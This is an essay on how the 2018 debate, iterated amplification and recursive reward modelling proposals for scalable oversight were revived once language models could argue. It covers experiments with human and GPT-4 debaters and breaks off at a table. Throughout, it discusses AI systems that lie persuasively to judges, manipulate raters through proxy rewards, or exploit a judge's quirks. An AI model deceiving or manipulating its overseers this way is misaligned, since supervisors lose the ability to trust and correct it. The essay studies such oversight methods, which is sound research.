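# What enabled old AI alignment proposals to be revived once capable language models existed

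## What were the old proposals, and why could they not be tested?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people want them to do. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for how people could train and correct a system whose work they could no longer judge, a problem the researchers expected to face later. The proposals are AI safety via debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In their intended form, all three need AI systems that can work through a question with a person in ordinary language, and in 2018 no system could do that well. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, later became good enough to argue, criticise and judge, and research on the proposals picked up again. That research continues, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), from a project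 with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites all three of the 2018 papers.

As models improved in those years, the original authors also moved to other laboratories and to government institutes, theorists extended the mathematics, and funding increased. Working out which of these changes the revival depended on requires knowing what the proposals needed.

### The supervision problem

A machine-learning system improves by following a training signal, which is a measure of how well it has done. In the board game Go, the rules supply the signal because the final score settles who won. For most useful work, a person has to supply it, and what a person can supply depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks on this basis. If people can do the task themselves, such as naming the object in a photograph, the system can copy them. If they can't do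 it but can recognize a good performance (the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip), they can score the system's attempts. Some tasks are harder still because a wrong answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so neither copying nor scoring is reliable.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work on this scale. Years of growth figures might eventually show whether a policy was good, but a learning algorithm needs feedback much sooner. Developers might instead train on something related that is easier to measure, such as customers' satisfaction ratings as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximizes those ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people who give them. Researchers use the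 term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system.

Irving and colleagues explained their method using the question of where to go on holiday, and the same example works for all three proposals. A traveller who hears only the answer "Alaska" can't tell whether a better place exists, because she hasn't studied most of the world's destinations and may not know which facts about them matter.

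### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, whose verdict is the training signal. Each debater answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers would train the debaters by self-play, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

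In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so the traveller, who is the judge, leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The complete case for Bali is an enormous tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, but the debate follows a single path through it, without listing every beach, air fare and temperature. If both debaters are strong, the loser would have steered towards a better path if one existed, so the outcome of a single path is evidence about the whole tree.

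Everything here rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They backed it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Alice, who argues that the answer is "true", wins under perfect play exactly when

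∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on to the end, where H accepts. With one statement and no opponent, this condition defines the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it defines PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

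Counting prime numbers shows how debate lets a weak judge settle a hard question. Alice claims a total for all the numbers up to 2ⁿ and a total for the lower half of that range, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is false, her total for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about n rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For n = 64, the range holds more than 10¹⁹ numbers and the debate takes about 64 rounds.

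The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this and discussed at length how real judges might break the scheme. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They may also be unable to follow a long exchange even if they could check each step in isolation. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, which don't reduce easily to one disputed point. Self-play might also cycle, with debaters that become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and are then beaten by a dishonest opponent. Irving and colleagues thought most of these worries were questions for experiment.

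Such experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. If judges did as well with a consultant as with two debaters, the opposing debater would not be helping them.

### Iterated amplification

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand an earlier idea of Christiano's, iterated amplification. Amplification relies on division of labour instead of an opponent. Someone who can't answer a hard question may still be able to break it into easier ones and combine the answers. The traveller might ask which places are warm in January, what each would cost, and whether she could get the papers in time. Copies of an AI system X answer these subquestions, and the human H weighs the answers and decides. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team of the human and the copies of X. The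 team should do at least a little better than X alone, so the researchers train X to predict the team's answer without the intermediate steps. That makes X a better assistant, which improves the team, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random. It then learns to copy the simple answers that the human can give unaided. This lets her answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns those answers too. To save her time, the researchers also train a second model, H′, to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answer that an exponentially large team of copies of her would give. She can't drop out of the process entirely, because only her values, such as how she trades warmth against cost, define a good holiday.

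The holiday example also shows a difference between debate and amplification. If the traveller can compare any two destinations, a two-turn debate is enough to find the best one, since Bob wins whenever he can name somewhere better than Alice's choice. Amplification has to compare destinations in successive rounds, about ten for a thousand destinations. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage of debate, but added that it disappears if developers also use adversarial training for the system that picks the subquestions.

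Christiano and colleagues did run experiments, on five algorithmic puzzles. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-coded algorithm took the human's place and split up the questions. X learned all five tasks at worst modestly slower than a system that learned from the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed to call the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

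This is evidence that a system can learn stably from a target built partly from its own earlier answers. It doesn't show whether people can break down the questions they care about, as the paper acknowledged. The paper also predicted that imitating a human questioner on realistic tasks would require far more data and possibly a high-quality language model.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, mostly at DeepMind) built on a simpler technique called reward modelling. A person scores a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the system is trained to earn high predicted scores. This assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For outcomes that are too hard to evaluate unaided, the paper proposed applying reward modelling repeatedly. Developers first train an agent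 A₁ on narrow tasks that the user can score alone. A₁ then helps the user score A₂'s attempts at a broader task, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

In the holiday example, A₂ would plan the whole trip. A₁ would do smaller jobs that the traveller can assess herself, such as adding up the costs or summarising weather records. She would use A₁'s reports to score A₂'s plans, and A₂ would learn from the scores. Leike and colleagues used the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, trace the characters and check the grammar, so that the user does not have to read an entire book before giving each score.

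Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano's version uses imitation. They acknowledged that if the evaluation omits some aspect of the task, the next agent can do anything with that aspect, and that one agent's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the mistakes stay within bounds, one can argue for the safety of the whole chain step by step, as in a proof by induction, but in 2018 nobody knew whether they would. Leike and colleagues proposed the recursive part as a research direction and illustrated it with hypothetical tasks.

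### The pixel experiment

Testing any of these methods requires a supervisor who is worse at the task than the system they supervise. This was hard to arrange in 2018 because AI systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues worked around the problem by withholding information from the judge, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

An information asymmetry exists when the debaters see a text or fact that the judge does not. In a capability gap, both sides have the same information but differ in skill or reasoning, as when a novice watching two Go masters sees every stone on the board but still can't tell why a move is good. The 2018 proposals were meant for capability gaps, but the experiment used an information asymmetry.

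The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to name a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the game, both players saw the complete digit. One argued for the true digit, and the other had to announce a false one at the start and stick to it. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge then picked whichever of the two claimed digits fit the six pixels better. All nine possible lies were played out for each image, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time.

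About half of the improvement over random pixels came from requiring the liar to commit to a lie in advance. Without that rule, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the six-pixel games. This fits the theory, since an honest player who knows what the lie will be can choose pixels that rule it out. It also suggests that the results of debates in language could depend heavily on the rules.

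The experiment is weak evidence about arguments in language, though. A player could choose which pixel to show but could not misreport it, so all the evidence the judge saw was true. In a conversation any sentence may be false, and the central claim is that false sentences are harder to defend than to attack. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web page that announced the paper, explains the result with the intuition that an image probably has more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. It's not clear that the same holds for the available arguments about Bali.

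The judge was also software with no prior opinions, so belief bias could not affect its decisions. The players chose their moves by search instead of learning to debate. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations and used the actual judge to evaluate them. This approximates ideal play but doesn't show whether training would produce it.

The paper also came with a website where three people could play a similar game, closer to a debate in language, using photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, true or false, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal play the honest side usually won. But the judge could spoil the game by asking both players to name as many details as they could in fifteen seconds, which is much easier when describing a real picture than when making one up. This trick might not work on AI debaters, which may lie fluently at any speed.

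### Why language had to wait

In its announcement of May 2018, OpenAI wrote that "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task", and gave this as its reason for using images instead. *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, a retrospective article in Quanta Magazine, reports that language models were too weak for an empirical test of debate until GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The two accounts agree, but the 2018 statement is better evidence because OpenAI wrote it before anyone knew what language models would become. The Quanta wording is the reporter's and comes about six years after the event.

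In March 2019, Irving said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, that full debates were out of reach for machines but very short ones might already be interesting. In such a debate, one system answers a question and another points to the phrase in the answer that looks doubtful.

GPT-2 did not solve the problem either. Three years later, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked Irving what had happened to debate. Irving, by then at DeepMind, replied that he was still building up to it and had not yet implemented the full system with long debates over many rounds. According to Quanta Magazine, the first empirical evidence that debates between language models help a judge find the truth came in 2024. Either the models needed to be much better than GPT-2, or something besides the models was missing too.

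Irving had meanwhile argued against waiting. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Amanda Askell pointed out that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns the human judge. They suspected that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a mistaken belief would reach better answers than she could alone, while one who clings to her biases would reward debaters for playing to them. There may be a threshold of ability between these outcomes, and nobody knew which side of it people fall on. Social scientists could investigate this without machine learning, because they know how to run experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge.

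Irving and Askell set out what a good test task would need. The experimenters must know the right answer so that they can score the result, but the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. A full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or one side could just write it out, but the judge needs a few facts that she can check. The debaters' manner should not reveal who is lying. A task using photographs of cats and dogs meets several of these conditions but is unrealistic. Irving and Askell preferred debates between experts in front of a layperson, and had informally tried a few on questions from theoretical computer science.

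In an early debate, even the layperson who had been present throughout sided with the liar. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had no way of noticing. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions. The original design did not allow the judge to speak during a debate, but by 2022 Irving thought it obvious that the judge should. People playing all the parts could find this flaw without any language model. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described further work on the human side of debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019.

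### What counts as a revival, and what counts as necessary

None of the three proposals had fallen out of favour by 2020. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called them "major contenders", though there was very little data on them. From here on, a revival means renewed research on a proposal, with new experiments or theorems, after a period in which researchers published little on it. The definition uses publications because they have dates, but it can miss unpublished work. Irving, for example, in his reply to Filan, regarded himself as having worked on debate all along. Researchers may also publish little because they are waiting for something, and whatever they were waiting for is then a good candidate for the cause of the revival.

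A circumstance that made a revival possible or easier is an enabling condition. It is a necessary condition if the revival would not have happened without it, and an incidental condition if it accompanied or enlarged a revival that would have happened anyway. Historians of a single field can't rerun the past with one thing removed, so claims of necessity are hard to establish. They are easier to refute, and there are two ways of doing it:

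- Find a revival of the same kind that went ahead without the condition. If one neglected proposal came back with no involvement from its original authors, then revivals of that kind don't need the original authors.
- Show that the revival began before the condition was in place. A grant programme that opened a year after the new experiments started can't have started them, unless the researchers began in expectation of the money.

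The words "of the same kind" matter because a new theorem about debate needs no language model, so a wave of theorems would not show that experiments on debate between machines could have been done without one. "Capable" must also be defined independently of those experiments, for example as able to sustain several rounds of argument about a text. If it just means good enough for the experiments that eventually took place, the claim that capable models were necessary is true by definition.

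Substitutes also make it harder to tell what was necessary. If either human debaters or good language models would have been enough to restart work on the judge's side of debate, then neither was necessary on its own, but having at least one of them was. When no counterexample turns up, the reason may only be that so few proposals have been revived, so the most useful evidence is what researchers said at the time about what was stopping them.

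## What did language models allow that human stand-ins did not?

Ought, a research non-profit, wrote in October 2019 that people played the machines' parts in most of its experiments because machine learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning" (*What we do and why*, 2019). Language models have since become more capable, and also cheap enough to play a part thousands of times. Both changes came in the same products, but they matter for different reasons. A model that argues badly is useless for testing debate at any price. Even a brilliant one would add little if it cost as much as a hired expert, since experimenters could already hire experts.

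### People in the AI's place

Ought was testing factored cognition, the assumption behind iterated amplification that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and give them to workers who never see the whole problem. In its first experiments, participants split up a task and combined the results. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of an answer, partly because any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks.

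The new set-up was close to debate. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters of the much longer review. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to get a plausible wrong answer accepted, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to choose between the two experts' answers.

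The trees still grew, and after more than two months one had not reached a verdict, although 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions. An unfinished tree is no evidence for or against the method, so Ought added a version in which the experts agree to explore a single path, as debaters do. Participants also found tricks that suited the rules of this particular game, rather than the good ways of questioning experts that Ought had hoped they would discover by playing. Ought acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

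Ought (2020) next ran a smaller experiment that was easier to score. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step of the argument. At least four participants judged each step without seeing the other steps, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. Participants did no better than chance without evidence. The method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly when it used two-level trees of subclaims.

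Ought chose the cut-offs for that figure after seeing the data, and another setting it tried gave 55%. It called the method brittle. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and the second expert could only quote from the review, which made some false claims hard to rebut. One such claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Ebert's review used the words "kids" and "brats" to mean immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear.

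The amount of labour matters as much as the accuracy. The two-level trees took 1,552 judgments, or about 32 per claim, and Ought wanted to reach five levels. If claims kept branching at the same rate, checking one claim about a film review with a five-level tree would take about 150 steps and more than 1,100 judgments.

Ought tried to give some of this work to GPT-2. A system built on the model answered about 30% of a set of multi-part factual questions by splitting them up and searching Google for each part. On numerical estimation puzzles, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's way of splitting the question matched the human one 15% of the time. Ought described these results as weak evidence that the approach might be promising. The model's low cost did not help because it could not yet do the work.

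The first problem with OpenAI's human debates of 2019 was quality rather than quantity. Barnes and colleagues had planned to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare the results statistically, but they worried that these workers would rush. They switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

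These debates were good at exposing faults in the rules. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered attention away from weak points, and used vague wording so they could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. Barnes and colleagues responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew where the argument would go. A debater who was being deliberately vague will then tend to give inconsistent answers.

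Experimenters can't get an earlier copy of a person at any price, so the researchers approximated one by having people play in pairs, among other workarounds. With a language model, the experimenter can rerun the same model on the transcript up to the chosen point. The rules even let a debater ask the copy the same question roughly ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. Copying is therefore a third advantage of models, separate from skill and price, and the people who designed the rules wanted it before they had a model that could use it.

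By 2020, the human debates had also revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument contains an error that neither side can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano then asked when people could trust what a model has learned by generalising from data. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably answer this better than more experiments with people.

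Human stand-ins were well suited to exposing flaws in the proposals, but their debates gave only weak evidence that the proposals would work with AI systems. If a person can win a debate with a lie, a stronger AI system presumably can too. But if people fail to find a winning lie, a system trained on thousands of verdicts may still find one.

### Models in one role at a time

The first serious uses of language models in these roles were at OpenAI and did not involve opposing debaters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, who had helped Ought adapt GPT-2, worked with colleagues to train a model from the GPT-3 family to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could write example summaries or compare summaries at each stage without reading the whole novel. This was a rough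 version of the novel-summarising assistants that Leike and colleagues had imagined in 2018.

William Saunders had led Ought's machine-learning projects. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), he and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, including their own, and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. This is close to the very short debates that Irving had thought in 2019 might already be interesting. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues noted in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if a model goes on to criticise its critiques, and then those criticisms, the exchange starts to look like a full debate.

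Summarising and criticising are easier than debating in one important respect, because neither requires a model to deliberately defend a false answer over several rounds against someone who knows it is false.

### The same task with people and with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues at New York University (NYU) ran the most direct test of whether a model could do that. They kept the task and the human judges the same, but had people argue in some sessions and OpenAI's GPT-4 argue in others.

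The task used hard questions about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the story, which was hidden from the judge. The experimenters assigned one debater the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Consultants defended an answer that was right half the time, and their character limits were doubled so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

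Judges earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. The first term rewards honest probabilities and the second discourages judges from dragging out the session until they have seen most of the story. Someone who says 50% at the start and leaves scores −1.

Nineteen people took part: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student with years of practice in Jewish legal argument. They produced 413 sessions.

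| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points when people argued (p = 0.04), but there was no sign of an advantage when GPT-4 argued. Human debate was also the only condition in which the average judge scored better than they would have by always answering 50%.

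GPT-4's accuracy figures did not differ significantly from either of the human ones, so the table alone doesn't show that it was a worse debater, but its behaviour is stronger evidence that it was. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 a score of 1.6 and human debaters 2.5.

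Above all, GPT-4 was worse than humans at deceiving judges. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was lying than when it was telling the truth, which explains much of why GPT-4 did well in consultancy. Debate is supposed to protect judges from persuasive liars, so measuring what the second debater adds requires a model that can lie persuasively.

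It's less clear that GPT-4 lacked the ability. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues said they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions. The experiment measured how well GPT-4 argued with those instructions. The conditions also weren't all run over the same period. The researchers developed consultancy in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, after months of human debates, and the pool of participants changed over that time. When they adjusted for differences between individual judges, the advantage of human debate over consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

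The human half of this study is a counterexample to one version of the claim that debate had to wait for capable models. It produced a positive result about human judges on a realistic reading task, using only students, stories and a website. Ought had used people for a similar reading task four years earlier. But the NYU paper opens with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and the difficulty of checking their outputs, so models may have motivated the human experiment even though they weren't needed to run it.

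Michael later told Quanta Magazine that another team, Khan, Hughes and colleagues, had got its models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". Their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), reported that debate between models helped both human and model judges.

### Training the debaters

Prompting a model shows only how it currently argues. Once researchers train debaters on the judge's verdicts, the cost of running debates matters as much as the debaters' skill.

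In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan set out Anthropic's plans for debate, with a person, another AI system or a mixture of the two as the judge. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), Anthropic's was the only earlier attempt to train debaters for scalable oversight, and it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Access to capable models was evidently not enough to make the training work, even at a company that builds them.

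Arnesen and colleagues, also at NYU, started with a much smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Its weights are public, so a university group can retrain it. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of the human debaters from the 2023 study and of Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters. It then debated copies of itself about the same kind of stories. At each turn the researchers sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate from each, and recorded a GPT-4 Turbo judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. They trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence.

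Training raised the debating model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. It also raised the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. A consultant trained in the same way became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted less, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

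The result supports the original theory less than it appears to. The 2018 case for debate relied on debaters refuting each other, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation influenced the judge. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Accuracy was 75% when the judge saw two consultants' speeches side by side, compared with 77% for debate. An eight-billion-parameter model could evidently find and present evidence well enough for training to help, but it remained doubtful whether it could refute an opponent's argument.

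Human debaters could not have supplied this much practice. The researchers generated a branching set of speeches for each side of 1,252 questions, and did this twice. Each set ended in four finished debates, which gave the judge about 20,000 to score. Michael and colleagues had collected 413 sessions in about seven months. At that pace, 20,000 debates would take 28 years. Even a far larger human team would struggle, and it would have to start again whenever someone changed the rules.

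The year of sessions with students was still useful after language models replaced them. Arnesen and colleagues trained both the debater and the judge partly on data from those sessions.

### What the difference in scale made possible

Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from pilot debates to final results. They expected that once AI debaters worked, researchers would be able to revise the rules of debate much faster. Later studies support this, at least in the volume of output they could collect. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used about five million model generations, or single pieces of model output, for their 2024 comparison of debate with other methods. One debate uses several generations, so the figure isn't a count of debates, but it is still far more than anyone could ask of hired debaters.

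*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tested both people and models. It analysed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. Each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. The researchers ran five experiments with people and over forty with models, covering different judges, panel sizes and ways of voting. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produce 200 debates in advance, which they could show to as many judges as they liked.

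The number of sessions matters most when effects are small. To detect a rise in accuracy from 74% to 78%, about the size of the gain from training, a researcher would need roughly 1,800 independent sessions in each of two conditions by the usual statistical standards. At the NYU group's pace, collecting the data for that one comparison would take about five years. A small team working with people can detect a ten-point difference with luck, but has little hope of detecting a four-point one.

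Cheap models also changed who could do this research. Ought's engineers built a web application to coordinate participants, and OpenAI hired contractors to debate. Arnesen and two colleagues used their university's computing centre and an open model. Most of Carro and colleagues work at Argentine universities and research institutes, with others in Italy, Spain and France, and none lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They trained no models, and their judges included small open models with four to eight billion parameters as well as commercial ones. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted their paper.

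Low cost brought more researchers into the field, but NYU had already entered it with human debaters and could presumably have continued that way, slowly. Falling prices were only part of the reason for the low cost, since OpenAI donated model use to both NYU studies. Outside researchers still have to use the models as the companies have trained them. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. Michael and colleagues had a more serious form of this problem with GPT-4.

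### Whether a model can stand in for the judge

Nearly all of this extra volume comes from using models as judges as well as debaters. But the proposals were meant to help people supervise AI systems, so seventy-five thousand verdicts from models might give a precise result that doesn't apply to human judges.

There is good evidence for the objection. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate than their prior beliefs had been, while most of the weaker model judges showed no comparable gain and some got worse. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Zachary Kenton told Quanta Magazine that models can be swayed by details such as which debater spoke last. A model judge may also be able to answer correctly without using the debate. The stories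 in the NYU experiments are in the public domain, and GPT-4's training data probably included them.

Having a human judge every debate was never realistic. In the full-scale training that Michael and colleagues sketched, people would judge a varied set of debates, a model would learn from their verdicts, the debaters would train against that model, and people would keep checking it on new subjects. The model judge is part of the method in this plan, so experiments that use one test something developers would build. Arnesen and colleagues tried a small version of this plan by retraining their judge on human verdicts. They also checked whether their debaters had merely learned that judge's quirks. The correlation between win rates with the retrained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants.

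A language model is an adequate judge for some purposes. Researchers can use one to test whether training debaters makes the judge more or less accurate, whether a rule change matters enough to try on people, and whether debaters learn to exploit the judge. A bad result is useful even if human judges would have done better, because developers who rely on an automated judge need to know if it is failing.

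Testing whether people reach the truth through debate requires human judges, and so does studying the habits that might stop them. In the NYU human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side had a chance to reply. A model's verdicts are poor evidence about that kind of human impatience. Studying belief bias requires people with prior beliefs about the question, which even the NYU study mostly lacked, because its judges had no opinion about stories they had never read. Questions of value, like the traveller's choice of holiday, also require people, because training a model to predict her verdict means getting verdicts from her first.

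## Did the experiments need a judge who was denied information?

In the NYU experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters had, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate for cases where the judge has the same information and is less capable. Hiding a text is much easier than creating a real gap in ability, and most of the early successes, including the pixel experiment, depended on hiding something from the judge. If debate only helps a judge who lacks the evidence, researchers reviving debate have tested a narrower claim than the original.

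### The reading task

Irving and Askell had asked for questions that the experimenters can mark but the judge can't answer, and a long text can supply them. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Contributors wrote and checked the questions after reading the whole passage. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of them, so skimming is often not enough. People scored 93.5% overall, and the language models that Pang and colleagues tried scored 55.4%.

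If the experimenters keep the story from the judge, anyone who has read it knows more than she does, and the experimenters still know the right answer because careful readers agreed on it. They can also measure how much she could improve. The lower limit is her accuracy when she sees only the question and the possible answers, and the upper limit is her accuracy when she can read the story.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some travellers. The right answer is that the ship must deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with the bounty hunters who are after the travellers. Under the NYU rules, each debater would defend one of these answers to a judge who can't read the story.

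The dishonest debater quotes the ship's machine, which says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. He adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Software marks the quotation as verified because its words match the story. The judge can be sure that the line is in the story, but the mark doesn't verify the debater's interpretation.

The honest debater could truthfully reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. It would be better to quote another line from the machine, that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The judge then has to decide which answer fits both lines. She does some reasoning, but she depends mainly on the honest debater to find the right sentence among thousands of words.

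### Judges who could look at the story

That question comes from an experiment in which judges had access to the story. The first debate studies on QuALITY limited judges' time instead of hiding the text.

In the earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers chose between the two answers, with the story on screen for 90 seconds. Each worker rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments.

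Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations that the writers had picked out. Adding the writers' arguments, which explained those quotations, brought no clear improvement. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

The opposing writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments from ten new writers in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The sixteen judges, who had done best in a pilot, now had up to five minutes per judgment. With the story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, and otherwise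 abstained. With only the story and quotations, the figures were 74.8% and 17.5%. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments.

These null results are narrower than the titles suggest. Even the judges who saw no arguments had quotations chosen by both sides, and those quotations are much of what debaters contribute when the judge can't see the story. The second study measured whether arguments help someone who already has the evidence and some time to check it.

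It's also hard to say how much the judges' access to the story mattered. Michael and colleagues later found that human debate beat consultancy. They had hidden the story from the judge, but they had also recruited practised debaters, let them respond to each other live, and let the judge ask questions. Any of these changes could have helped.

### Judges who could not

The clearest result from experiments that hid a story from the judge came from Khan and colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. The debater wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues compared the verdicts of human and model judges.

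| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
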